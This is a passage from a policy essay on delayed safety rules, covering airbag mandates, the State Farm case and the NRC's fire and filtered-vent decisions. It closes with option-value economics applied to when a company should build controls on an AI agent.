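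The interlock also made the agency more cautious about unrelated controls. When NHTSA addressed screens that distract drivers in 2013, it issued voluntary guidelines rather than a rule. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst trace that choice partly to the interlock of nearly forty years earlier.

### The airbag rule and the *State Farm* decision

NHTSA had seen the interlock as a stopgap. It wanted passive restraints, such as airbags or belts that wrap themselves around the occupant, which work without any action by the person in the car. The agency gave notice of such a rule in July 1969. Carmakers objected, sued and lobbied the White House, and the rule's start date was repeatedly postponed.

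General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped, saying that customers weren't interested. Other carmakers also proposed to introduce passive restraints voluntarily, usually when a rule was coming. *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles* describes how they changed their plans each time the government altered or delayed the rule. Most of the original airbag suppliers gave up on the market.

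In December 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, concluded that passive restraints were practical but that the public would resist them, as it had recently resisted the ignition interlock. He suspended the requirement and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. The next secretary dropped that plan in 1977 and ordered passive restraints in all new cars, starting with the largest 1982 models.

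The Reagan administration repealed the order in 1981, before it took effect. NHTSA reasoned that carmakers would meet it almost entirely by installing automatic belts, that most of these would be easy to detach, and that drivers would detach them. It concluded that the order would cost a lot and save few lives.

Insurers challenged the repeal and won. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA hadn't given an adequate reason for it. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it hadn't considered doing so. The carmakers wanted the Court to judge the repeal as leniently as an agency's refusal to make a rule in the first place, but the Court held that revoking a safety standard takes as much justification as creating one.

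This gives American regulators odd incentives by making it fairly hard to remove a safeguard that is already law and fairly easy to keep refusing one that nobody has adopted. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, declined for decades to require train control.

### Belt laws as a way out

The Court left NHTSA to reconsider, and in July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule. Carmakers would have to fit passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 cars, rising to all of their 1990 cars. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two thirds of the population had passed belt-use laws that met federal criteria.

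Carmakers now had a reason to campaign for belt laws, and they set up an organisation to do it. New York passed the first law in 1984, and 41 other states had passed their own by 1992. The states didn't meet Dole's threshold in time, so passive restraints were required as well.

The laws raised belt use much more than any device had, even though Americans surveyed in 1978 had preferred automatic protection in new cars, by two to one, to policies that forced people to buckle up. Police enforcement helped a great deal. In 2002 belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% elsewhere. By 2025, when 35 states allowed such stops, the gap had narrowed to about three percentage points.

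Most carmakers first complied with Dole's rule by installing automatic belts. Many of these had a motorised shoulder strap and a separate lap belt, and people who forgot to fasten the lap belt could slide out under the strap in a crash. Drivers found these systems cumbersome, and carmakers moved to airbags. Chrysler put driver airbags in all its 1990 cars. Congress then required airbags for the driver and front passenger in every car built from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. By that time the industry had largely stopped opposing airbags.

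### Lives lost to the delay

Mashaw and Harfst write that airbags were ready for mass use many years before the mandate, and that thousands of people died because of the delay. They don't give a calculation, but estimates of lives saved allow a rough check.

NHTSA found from crash data that an airbag reduces a driver's risk of death by about 11% across all crashes, and used that figure to estimate how many lives airbags had saved. The total reached 27,022 by July 2008, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, and 28,244 six months later. That increase equals about 2,400 lives a year, at a time when roughly four fifths of vehicles had a driver airbag. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety cites an estimate of 70,000 lives saved by the end of 2019. If the totals are comparable, airbags saved an average of nearly 3,800 lives a year from 2009 to 2019.

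The repeal and its aftermath delayed passive restraints by about five years, from the 1982 models to the 1987 models. If airbags had spread at the same pace but started five years sooner, they would eventually have saved about 12,000 to 19,000 more lives. This estimate is probably too high for the repeal alone, because carmakers were planning automatic belts for the 1982 models. But few people wore seat belts in the early 1980s, and airbags do more for people without them. It seems safe to say that the delay led to thousands of additional deaths.

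*Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) compared regulators' 1984 forecast with real crashes and the actual cost of airbags, and found that airbags were less cost-effective than the forecast implied.

In *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans complains that no other safety device has received so much attention and money. His comparison at Science Serving Society shows that American road deaths fell by 16% between 1979 and 2002, while those in Britain, Canada and Australia fell by 46% to 51%. Evans blames diverging safety policies. But these figures are total deaths, so faster American growth in population or driving could explain part of the gap, and they don't isolate the effect of airbags. The comparison fits better with the case for earlier belt laws, since Canada and Australia had belt use above 90% when the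 United States was still at about 75%.

The delay also limited the evidence, because so few cars had airbags before the late 1980s that NHTSA had few real crashes from which to learn how well they worked or whom they hurt. Mashaw and Harfst see the same circularity in the agency's more recent policy of waiting to require a technology until it is common enough to supply the data that would justify the requirement.

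### Old cars and new rules

A belt-use law covered every car that had belts as soon as it took effect, whatever the car's age. The airbag rule applied only to new cars. Under this kind of exemption, called grandfathering, a feature spreads only as people replace old cars with new ones. NHTSA estimated that 82% of vehicles on the road had driver airbags in 2009, more than a decade after the final deadline, and expected the share to reach only 92% by 2020.

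The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) estimates that side airbags and antilock brakes take 31 years to reach 95% of registered vehicles, and that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, takes 34, according to Automotive Fleet. Side airbags reached the first quarter of vehicles in only ten years, so most of the 31 years come after that point. Automotive Fleet also reported a later HLDI forecast that rear cameras will reach 95% in 2039 and automatic emergency braking in 2045.

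A legal requirement shortens the time a safety feature takes to reach most cars, but by less than one might hope. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) calculated that a mandate starting with 2016 models would bring some features to 95% of cars up to six years sooner. Its parent organisation had given a figure of 15 years for collision warnings, and Mashaw and Harfst think the difference needs more study. The average American car or light truck was also older in 2014 (11.4 years) than in 1995 (8.4 years), so cars sold without a feature while a rule is delayed now stay on the road longer.

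Because cars are replaced slowly, a bad design also stays on the road for decades after carmakers sell it, as happened with the first airbags.

### Airbags that killed

By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 296 people in crashes they would otherwise probably have survived. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Airbags saved about 95 people for each one they killed, but front-seat passengers aged 12 and under were more likely to die with a first-generation airbag than without one.

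Many of the crashes were minor. In September 1995 a five-month-old girl in California was riding in a correctly fastened rear-facing seat in the front of a Toyota Camry when it crashed. The impact changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph, but the airbag hit the back of her seat, and she died of skull fractures and brain injury. The most common victims were older children who wore no belt, or wore it wrongly, and slid towards the dashboard as the driver braked.

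*An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) explains that the force came from the way NHTSA tested airbags. In one required test, the car hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph with unbelted dummies in the front seats. To catch a large, unbelted adult, an airbag has to fill very fast, and in some designs the first two or three inches of its path were extremely dangerous. The Mercatus Center (1998) pointed out in a comment on the rules that the dummies represented an average-sized man. NHTSA tested without belts because most people who died in crashes in the 1980s weren't wearing them, so the failure to get people to wear seat belts made airbags more dangerous.

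The fix came quickly once NHTSA decided on it. In March 1997 the agency let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier test with a sled test, in which the car slows down more gradually. Carmakers could then put less gas in the airbags, and many also changed how the bags folded or moved them further from the occupant. Vehicles that qualified under the new test made up about 70% of sales for the 1998 model year and nearly all sales by the start of the 1999 model year.

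From 1998 to 2003, airbags killed 353 children per billion vehicle-years in the older vehicles and 62 in the newer ones, a drop of 83%. NHTSA had feared that weaker airbags might raise deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16%, but Kahane found no significant change, so the extra force had endangered children without measurably helping the adults it was meant to protect.

None of this changed the airbags already on the road. NHTSA used warning labels for those cars, let some owners install an off switch, and joined a campaign to move children to the back seat. The share of parents who thought the front seat of a car with a passenger airbag was safe for a child of eight or under fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% by 2002. From 2003, carmakers also phased in airbags that can detect a small passenger and inflate gently or stay off.

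### Would a smaller start have found the fault?

General Motors built too few cars with airbags in the 1970s for deaths to reveal the danger to children. Before 1998, passenger airbags killed about 0.9 children per million vehicle-years. At that rate, 10,000 cars driven for ten years would cause an average of 0.09 deaths, so the chance of even one death would be about one in twelve. The risk in the 1970s may have been different, because General Motors used another airbag design and fewer people wore belts. Even at three times the rate, the chance would be less than one in four.

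Coleman's demonstration would have been large enough to reveal the danger to children. If all 500,000 cars had carried passenger airbags of the later type, the expected toll would have been about two child deaths in five years and four in ten years. Investigators were already examining airbag crashes individually, so they would probably have noticed these deaths. The 1977 order that replaced the demonstration was meant to save lives sooner, but its repeal left the country without either the rule or the data the demonstration would have produced.

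Testing could have revealed the danger of forceful airbags without any deaths. Before NHTSA approved the weaker airbags, it set off airbags close to dummies and found that less force would help. Similar tests with child-sized dummies could have come before mass production. According to Automotive Fleet, opponents of the rule had warned that airbags could harm children. In 1991, NHTSA itself cautioned parents about child seats in cars with airbags.

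NHTSA confirmed the first death of a child from a passenger airbag in 1993, when carmakers had sold only about 2 million vehicles with them. Carmakers sold almost 40 million more from the 1994 to 1997 model years, before the airbags were redesigned. Pausing passenger airbags in 1993 would have sacrificed relatively little protection. By NHTSA's count, passenger airbags had saved an estimated 164 people and killed 32 by November 1996, while driver airbags had saved 1,500 and killed 19. Jeffrey Runge, who later ran the agency, cited the airbag deaths of the 1990s as one reason for phasing in a side-airbag rule slowly.

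## Nuclear reactors: rules that came after the plants, 1975 to 2015

A nuclear reactor can run for 40 years or more, so old reactors are replaced more slowly than old cars without airbags. Regulators who learn of a danger after construction must either make the owner rebuild part of the plant or accept the danger for decades.

After a fire in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered changes at existing plants, but it granted many of them exemptions, and some were still working to comply about 40 years later. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it required better vents but not the filters its own staff had recommended.

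### The Browns Ferry fire

Around noon on 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, a common method in the industry. A draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane foam that sealed the gap, and the fire spread along the cables. Water eventually put the fire out, but only after seven hours, partly because the people in charge had believed that water on live cables would do more harm than the fire.

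A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so plants have backup cooling systems in case the first ones fail. At Browns Ferry, the cables for safety systems and their backups ran close together, including in a room directly below the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. A fire there damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of its own (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Operators still shut both reactors down without damaging the fuel or releasing radioactive material.

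Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event disables several systems meant to back each other up. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the NRC's review of the accident, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) pointed out that the government had approved construction in 1966 on the knowledge of that time, and that much of what seemed obvious after the fire had not been obvious before.

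That defence is fair for the cable layout but weaker for the foam. Federal safety bulletins had described polyurethane fires in 1963, 1967 and 1974. American nuclear plants had also reported 39 fire-related incidents since 1968, according to *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025), which includes a history of the fire rules. Regulators knew that plants caught fire, but they hadn't fully grasped that one fire could also disable the backup systems.

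Separating the cables would have been cheap while Browns Ferry was still being designed. A designer could have routed the second set through another room, and the builders would have bought somewhat more cable. A typical boiling-water reactor, the type at Browns Ferry, contains about 360 miles of cable. Once the plant is finished, engineers who want to move some of it have to find a new route, cut and seal openings in walls, and test everything the cables connect to.

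Operators may have to find a plant's cables before they can protect them from fire. When plants began detailed fire studies in the 2000s, NRC officials came to believe that many operators didn't know exactly where important cables ran, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Taylor and McGrattan write that moving cables 20 feet apart would have been "prohibitively expensive" in plants built before 1979.

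### The 1980 fire rules

The NRC began by publishing guidance in 1976, with one version for new plants and another for existing ones. The version for existing plants offered alternatives where the new-plant guidance would be "difficult or impossible to apply" without major changes. Most owners agreed to most of what the NRC wanted, and the agency aimed to have the work finished by November 1980.

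Some owners continued to resist particular requirements. Everyone accepted that a plant needed a fire brigade on every shift, for example, but the NRC wanted at least five people and some owners thought three or four would be enough. The agency could have issued separate orders, but Minogue (1980), in *Fire Protection Actions*, estimated that it might need as many as 50, each taking about four months of staff work. That is nearly 17 years of staff time, not counting any hearings, while a single rule would take about six months.

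The NRC's proposed rule, *Fire Protection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (1980), would have barred plants from running after 1 November 1980 unless they had finished most of the changes. The agency expected to approve "few, if any, extensions". It published the final rule on 19 November, 18 days after that deadline.

The rule applied to plants that were operating before 1979, and the NRC put similar conditions in the licences of newer ones. Where both sets of shutdown equipment shared an area, the owner had to protect one set in one of three ways:

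- Keep the two sets more than 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible between them, and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system.
- Put a barrier between them that can withstand a fire for three hours.
- Enclose one set in a one-hour barrier and install detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system.

An owner who could do none of these had to provide another way to shut the reactor down.

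Some owners who had acted quickly after the fire now had to pay again. They had coated their cables with fire-retardant material, which the NRC had accepted under its 1976 guidance. Tests then showed that coatings slowed a fire but didn't stop the cables from burning, and that some brands worked much better than others. The NRC therefore counted coated cables as combustible, so they couldn't lie in the 20-foot gap. Connecticut Light and Power sued on the industry's behalf. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, but criticised the NRC for explaining its technical basis poorly.

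Many owners asked for exemptions instead of moving cables. They had to show that the plant could still shut down safely, and by 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 requests. In place of a barrier, owners often relied on a worker to go to a pump or valve during a fire and operate it by hand. One site relied on 584 of these manual actions. At another, workers would have to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008).

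Most exemptions probably did little harm. In the late 1990s the NRC examined 169 of them at 13 reactors and judged that only five might add significantly to the risk. Some exemptions covered very small departures from the rule. In 2008 one plant found that two systems were 17½ feet apart instead of 20, and the NRC took eight months to approve an exemption. But the 1990s study covered only exemptions the NRC had granted. From 2000, inspectors found that plants were also relying on manual actions the NRC had never formally approved.

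### Barriers that failed their tests

The fire wraps were a more serious problem. Where plant owners couldn't separate cables, they wrapped them in material meant to block fire for one or three hours. One popular wrap, Thermo-Lag, had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed new ones in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency and plant owners had accepted test results that turned out to be false.

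Another wrap, Hemyc, had poor or inconclusive results in small tests in 1993. The NRC didn't begin full-scale testing until 2001, and Hemyc failed to last an hour. In 2006, 13 years after the first warning and 31 years after the fire, the agency told plants how to correct the problem. Until they made repairs, many plants used fire watches, in which employees stand guard or patrol for signs of fire. On a visit to one plant, GAO found that it had kept a fire watch going for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals.

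So a plant could count as protected for years because it had bought an approved product, even though the product didn't work. Testing the wraps independently before owners installed them would have been much cheaper than finding and replacing them afterwards.

In 2004 the NRC offered an alternative standard based on fire risk instead of distances and barriers. An owner could calculate how likely a fire was in each area and how much damage it would do, then spend money where the risk was highest. The owner of one site with two reactors expected this to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions. By 2012, the owners of 47 of the country's 104 reactors had switched or planned to.

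One of two pilot plants budgeted $5 million to $10 million for the switch but spent $20 million, because the analysis was expensive and showed that the plant needed more changes. If all 29 plants that were switching spent that much, the total would be $580 million, though later plants may have spent less by learning from the pilots. The NRC expected to decide on the last applications in 2016, 41 years after the fire at Browns Ferry. That plant was still waiting for approval in March 2015, according to Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

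Between the Browns Ferry fire in 1975 and 2012, no fire at an American plant threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely, even though plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007 alone. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because Browns Ferry was the only such fire before them. The early changes may have removed most of the danger, in which case the later decades of work added fairly little safety. The plants may also have been lucky.

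### The backfit rule

The NRC considered making the 2004 standard compulsory but didn't, largely because its backfit rule limits the changes it can impose on a plant that already has a licence. "Backfit" is the nuclear industry's word for a retrofit. The rule's cost test doesn't cover changes imposed before 21 October 1985, so the 1980 fire rules didn't have to pass it.

The text is in eCFR's *Backfitting*, part of the government's online collection of regulations. For a plant with an operating licence, it works like this:

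1. The NRC asks whether the proposal is a backfit. It is one if a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old rule, would change the plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation.
2. The NRC checks whether an exception applies. It can skip the cost test if the change brings the plant into line with existing requirements, if the public needs it for "adequate protection", or if the agency is redefining what counts as adequate. It still has to document its reasons.
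3. If no exception applies, the staff analyse the costs and benefits. They consider nine factors where relevant, including the risk to the public, radiation doses to workers, the cost of keeping the plant shut during the work, and whether the change would make the plant harder to run.
4. The NRC can impose the change only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the benefit justifies the cost.

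If a plant falls short of adequate protection, the NRC must require a fix whatever the cost, and can consider cost only when choosing between fixes that would work. Every improvement beyond adequate protection has to pass the cost test.

The rule therefore shifts the burden of proof from the applicant, who must show that the design is safe enough before the plant is licensed, to the regulator, who must show that any later change is worth making. An engineer who proposes separating two cables at the design stage may need only a good reason, but the same proposal for a licensed plant can take years of analysis. GAO reports that NRC officials said deciding whether to adopt a new requirement usually takes several years.

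There are good reasons for the backfit rule. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC demanded many changes at plants that were running or under construction. Defenders of the rule say these demands raised costs and caused disorder, because owners had to make many changes at once without knowing which would matter or whether the requirements would change again. The owners who had bought cable coatings could reasonably have made the same complaint. Changes can also make a plant less safe by exposing workers to radiation or complicating its operation. The NRC says formal review brings discipline and predictability, and makes the best use of its own and the owners' resources.

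The rule is less convincing when the NRC treats compliance as proof of safety. Agency officials told GAO that plants meeting the older fire rules, including through exemptions, are safe by definition, so the agency had no plans to reconsider requiring the newer standard. When the staff considered revising other reactor rules in 1998, they also worried that compulsory changes could make plants under the existing rules look less safe. That is a poor reason not to require a safeguard, because if the new rules would make plants safer, plants without them are in fact less safe.

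### Filtered vents

A containment is the strong, sealed structure around a reactor. In a severe accident, steam and hydrogen can build up inside until the structure leaks or bursts, so operators may open a vent to lower the pressure. Venting also releases radioactive material, but a filter, such as a tank of water or a bed of sand, catches much of it.

Sweden fitted a filtered vent at its Barsebäck plant in 1985 and at its other reactors by the end of 1988. France and Germany also adopted filters after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Japanese companies added vents to their boiling-water reactors in the 1990s, but without separate filters. The companies relied on the pool of water inside the containment to trap some of the radioactive material.

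At Fukushima in 2011, operators without power struggled to open the vents. Doug True, an engineering consultant quoted in Power Magazine, blamed slow decisions and hard-to-open valves for delays that led to hydrogen explosions. Filters might have made the decision to vent easier, since operators would have had less reason to fear contaminating the surrounding area, but they wouldn't have made the valves easier to open. Japan's new 2013 safety rules required boiling-water reactors to have filtered vents before they could restart.

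The United States had about 30 reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's, including the three at Browns Ferry. In 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents, under the exception for adequate protection. Its staff then compared four options: requiring nothing more, requiring vents that would also work during a meltdown, adding filters, and letting each plant develop its own strategy for containing an accident. In November 2012 the staff recommended filters.

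The NRC staff's case for filters had to pass the cost test. Staff called filters a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement", but they relied on judgement as well as calculation. They argued that these containments were vulnerable, and that an extra layer of protection was valuable because nobody could predict a severe accident well. According to an NRC memo, the commissioners asked in January 2013 for a list of earlier cases in which staff had used such arguments when the numbers alone might not justify a change, which suggests they doubted that the numbers were enough.

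The NRC estimated that a filtered vent would cost up to $15 million per reactor, while others said $30 million or more. For 30 reactors, that is roughly $450 million to $900 million. As an example of the cost test, suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident in which a filter would help. The chance over 20 years is about 1 in 5,000, so a $15 million filter would have to prevent $75 billion of damage in such an accident to pay for itself. If the yearly chance were twice as high, it would have to prevent $37.5 billion.

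Neither figure is absurd. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, but much of that was for dismantling the reactors, which would have been necessary even with a filter. The answer depends heavily on a very small probability that nobody can measure directly.

In March 2013 the NRC's commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters immediately. Three of the four wanted to consider filters through the slower rulemaking process, according to Beyond Nuclear. The NRC did order vents that could work during a meltdown. Beyond Nuclear objected that operators with unfiltered vents might have to choose between damaging the containment and contaminating the public. Beyond Nuclear (2014) reported that the agency declined in December 2014 to reconsider.

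NRC staff later dropped their own proposal. After more detailed analysis, they estimated that a long power failure was less likely to damage a reactor core than they had thought in 2012. They were also more confident in their calculations, so they gave less weight to uncertainty. In August 2015 the Commission stopped work on a rule and did not require filters.

The decision was reasonable on those estimates, much as postponing train control was on its safety benefits alone. But the age of the plants also made filters harder to justify. If the reactor in the example had 40 years left to run instead of 20, its filter would need to prevent only about $37.5 billion of damage to be worth its cost. Each year of delay shortens the time a retrofit can be useful, so a safeguard that was worth buying when a plant opened can fail the cost test later, even if the danger and the price haven't changed.

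## The economics of waiting, 1974 to 2026

The dispute over filtered vents was about whether to pay a known sum to guard against an accident that would probably never happen. Economists have a theory of when to spend money this way and when to wait for more information. It began in 1974 with a problem about wild land, and in the last few years economists have extended it to AI. Whether it is better to act or wait depends on a few facts, such as how likely the evidence is to arrive and how much a retrofit costs.

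### Option value

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out a simple version. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or leave it alone and decide later, when they will know whether it is worth more wild or built on.

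Analysts often replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the land use with the highest net benefit, as Fisher admits to having done. This method leaves out the value of being able to choose later. A planner who hasn't built can see what the land turned out to be worth before deciding, but building removes that choice. The choice is never worth less than zero and is usually worth something, so development should have to do better than break even on average, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

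Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. Their example is a widget factory, shown here with invented numbers. The factory costs $100 million and makes one batch of widgets a year, forever. A batch sells for $10 million today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $15 million or $5 million, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, it can expect $110 million of sales in today's money, for a profit of $10 million. If it waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth $165 million, for a profit of $65 million. If the price falls, the company won't build and will lose nothing. The average profit from waiting is $32.5 million, or about $29.5 million in today's money, which is $19.5 million more than the profit from building now.

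Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule: invest only when deferring costs more than the information is worth.

Fisher argued that the land and factory versions are equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher's option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from waiting, after subtracting the loss from delay. In the factory example the two differ by only about $0.9 million, the amount the company would lose by taking a $10 million profit a year late. With a safety control the gap can be much larger, because the loss from delay includes any harm that happens in the meantime.

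Waiting also has to produce information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that option value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

### Permanent harm and money that can't be recovered

In the land problem, the permanent step is the harmful one, so option value favours caution. The choice is less simple for safety controls because the spending on them can be permanent too. A reactor owner who reroutes cables can't get the money back if the fire risk turns out to be small.

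Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this tension in climate policy. Society may want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, or spend less on pollution equipment now in case it turns out to be a waste. In an earlier model, Kolstad found that faster learning favored cutting emissions sooner if society could recover the cost. If some of the cost was unrecoverable, uncertainty could favor either cutting sooner or waiting.

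Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, worked out how large these effects can be. In his basic model, a pollutant builds up and the harm from each ton changes unpredictably over time. The government can pay once, with no refund, to stop the emissions. An ordinary cost-benefit test would have it act as soon as the expected benefit equals the cost. Pindyck found that it should hold out for more than that, by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

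γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ is how much the harm per ton fluctuates in a year. With a discount rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm should be twice as large as the ordinary test requires before the government acts. With fluctuations of 10%, it should be about 1.4 times as large.

Permanent damage, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner. In another of Pindyck's examples, the size of the pollutant stock is uncertain instead. The government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons if 2% of the pollutant decays each year, but at 6.7 million if none does. Making the stock four times as unpredictable raises the threshold without decay to 16.2 million.

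In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always led to more delay, but he warned that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable might be extreme. Saphores and Carr modelled a similar choice and found that when uncertainty is large enough, society should curb emissions immediately. So a company or government that cites uncertainty as a reason to wait also has to ask whether acting too early or waiting too long would be easier to undo.

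Whether the company can undo its agent's action depends on the action. Once a supplier has read a confidential email, the company can't undo the disclosure, but a bank may be able to reverse a payment. Controls also vary in how easily they can be undone. The company can remove a spending cap in a minute if it proves unnecessary, but it can't recover six months of engineering work on a permission system.

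### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company can build a control now for 10. There is a 20% chance that the risk is real. If it is real and the company waits, it suffers 20 of early damage. After that, there is a 70% chance that evidence arrives and the company retrofits the control for 50, five times the original price. If the evidence doesn't arrive, the company suffers another 100 of damage. If the risk isn't real, waiting costs nothing.

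The expected cost of waiting has three parts:

- Early damage: 0.2 × 20 = 4
- The retrofit: 0.2 × 0.7 × 50 = 7
- Later damage when no evidence arrives: 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

That comes to 17, so the company should spend 10 and build the control now.

If the evidence is certain to arrive and the retrofit costs no more than building the control at the start, waiting costs 4 + 2 = 6, and the company should wait. With the evidence still certain, waiting stays cheaper until the retrofit costs three times as much as building at the start. Even if the two cost the same, waiting stops being cheaper if early damage would exceed 40 or if the chance that the risk is real exceeds one third.

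In this example, good evidence matters more than a cheap retrofit. With a 70% chance of evidence, the early damage and the undetected later damage add up to 10, so waiting would be no better than building the control now even if the retrofit were free. The 70% also has to include the chance that somebody acts on the evidence, which the history of train control suggests is far from certain.

The company can also prepare by spending 2 now on logs and attachment points, which are places in the software where engineers can connect a control later. Suppose this cuts the retrofit cost ratio to 1.5 and raises the chance of timely evidence to 95%. The total is then 9.85: 2 for the preparation, 4 for early damage, 2.85 for the retrofit and 1 for undetected damage.

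That is only slightly better than building the full control now. Building now would be better if the preparation cost more than 2.15, left the ratio above about 1.58, or raised detection to less than about 94%. The choice is even more sensitive to the probability of the risk, which is usually what people know least about.

| Chance that the risk is real | Build now | Wait | Prepare, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
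| 2% | 10 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 17 | 9.85 |
| 40% | 10 | 34 | 17.7 |

Preparing is the cheapest choice when the chance is between about 4% and 20%. The company should wait if the chance is lower and build if it is higher. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

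The example leaves out some risks of acting early. The company might build the wrong control, as Wei and Xiong fear with permissions written tool by tool. With an even chance of having to rebuild it at full price, building now would cost 15, still less than waiting but much more than preparing. A control can also do harm, as the first airbags did. If the expected harm were 8, building now would cost 18, slightly more than waiting.

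If false alarms led the company to retrofit in 5% of cases where there was no real risk, the cost of waiting would rise by 2.

### Lock-in and its critics

The retrofit cost ratio of 5 in the example is an assumption, but two papers from the 1980s help explain why real ratios can be high. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David published a short history of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew QWERTY. David argued that this kept an inferior layout in use long after August Dvorak designed a better one in the 1930s.

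Four years later the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of the process. In it, people choose in turn between two technologies with network effects, which Arthur treated as a case of increasing returns. Suppose a buyer thinks technology B is 5 points better than technology A, but each existing user adds a point to a technology's value. Once A has at least 6 more users than B, this buyer will choose A. If a few early buyers happen to favour A, it can get far enough ahead that everyone after them chooses it too, even if B would have served them better.

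The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. Supporters relied on wartime US Navy tests that Dvorak may have helped to run. A more careful government test in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that harmful lock-in was rarer than economists claimed. An early choice can last because nothing better exists, or because switching would cost more than it was worth. People can also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. None of these cases shows that a market has failed. If a better product is worth the cost of switching, its owner can profit by making the switch easier, for example with discounts or training.

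This reply is more persuasive for keyboards than for safety controls, because it depends on someone profiting from the change. Much of the benefit of automatic couplers went to brakemen, who could not buy them for the railways. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that an old design isn't necessarily a mistake. The European screw coupler, for example, may not be worth replacing from the industry's point of view.

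Lock-in could affect the design of AI itself. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) worries that developers will concentrate on a few designs and discover their harms only when the alternatives are too far behind to take over. He points to research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped early technical choices more than safety or efficiency did. He suggests public funding for designs that companies neglect, so that regulators have something to switch to.

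### Do late software fixes cost more?

Many software engineers would consider a ratio of 5 low. A common rule is that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* made the rule famous. It used data from large 1970s projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed the cost of a fix rising about 100-fold before the software reached customers. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

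In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence behind this rule and found surprisingly little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One published table listed nine supposed studies of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four were fictitious examples. Even so, when Menzies and colleagues surveyed working engineers about 11 common beliefs in their field, the engineers agreed most strongly with a version of this rule.

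They then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico. Developers had recorded how long they spent finding and fixing defects at each stage. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix during the first review of the requirements, 10 minutes when developers tested individual pieces of code, 33 minutes when they combined the pieces, and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system.

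The hardest mistakes didn't follow Boehm's curve either. For requirements mistakes, the 90th percentile of fix time tripled, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 minutes in the test of the whole system. Most of the differences in the study were too small or too noisy to be statistically significant. The one exception was a threefold increase for planning errors that developers didn't fix until they tested individual pieces of code.

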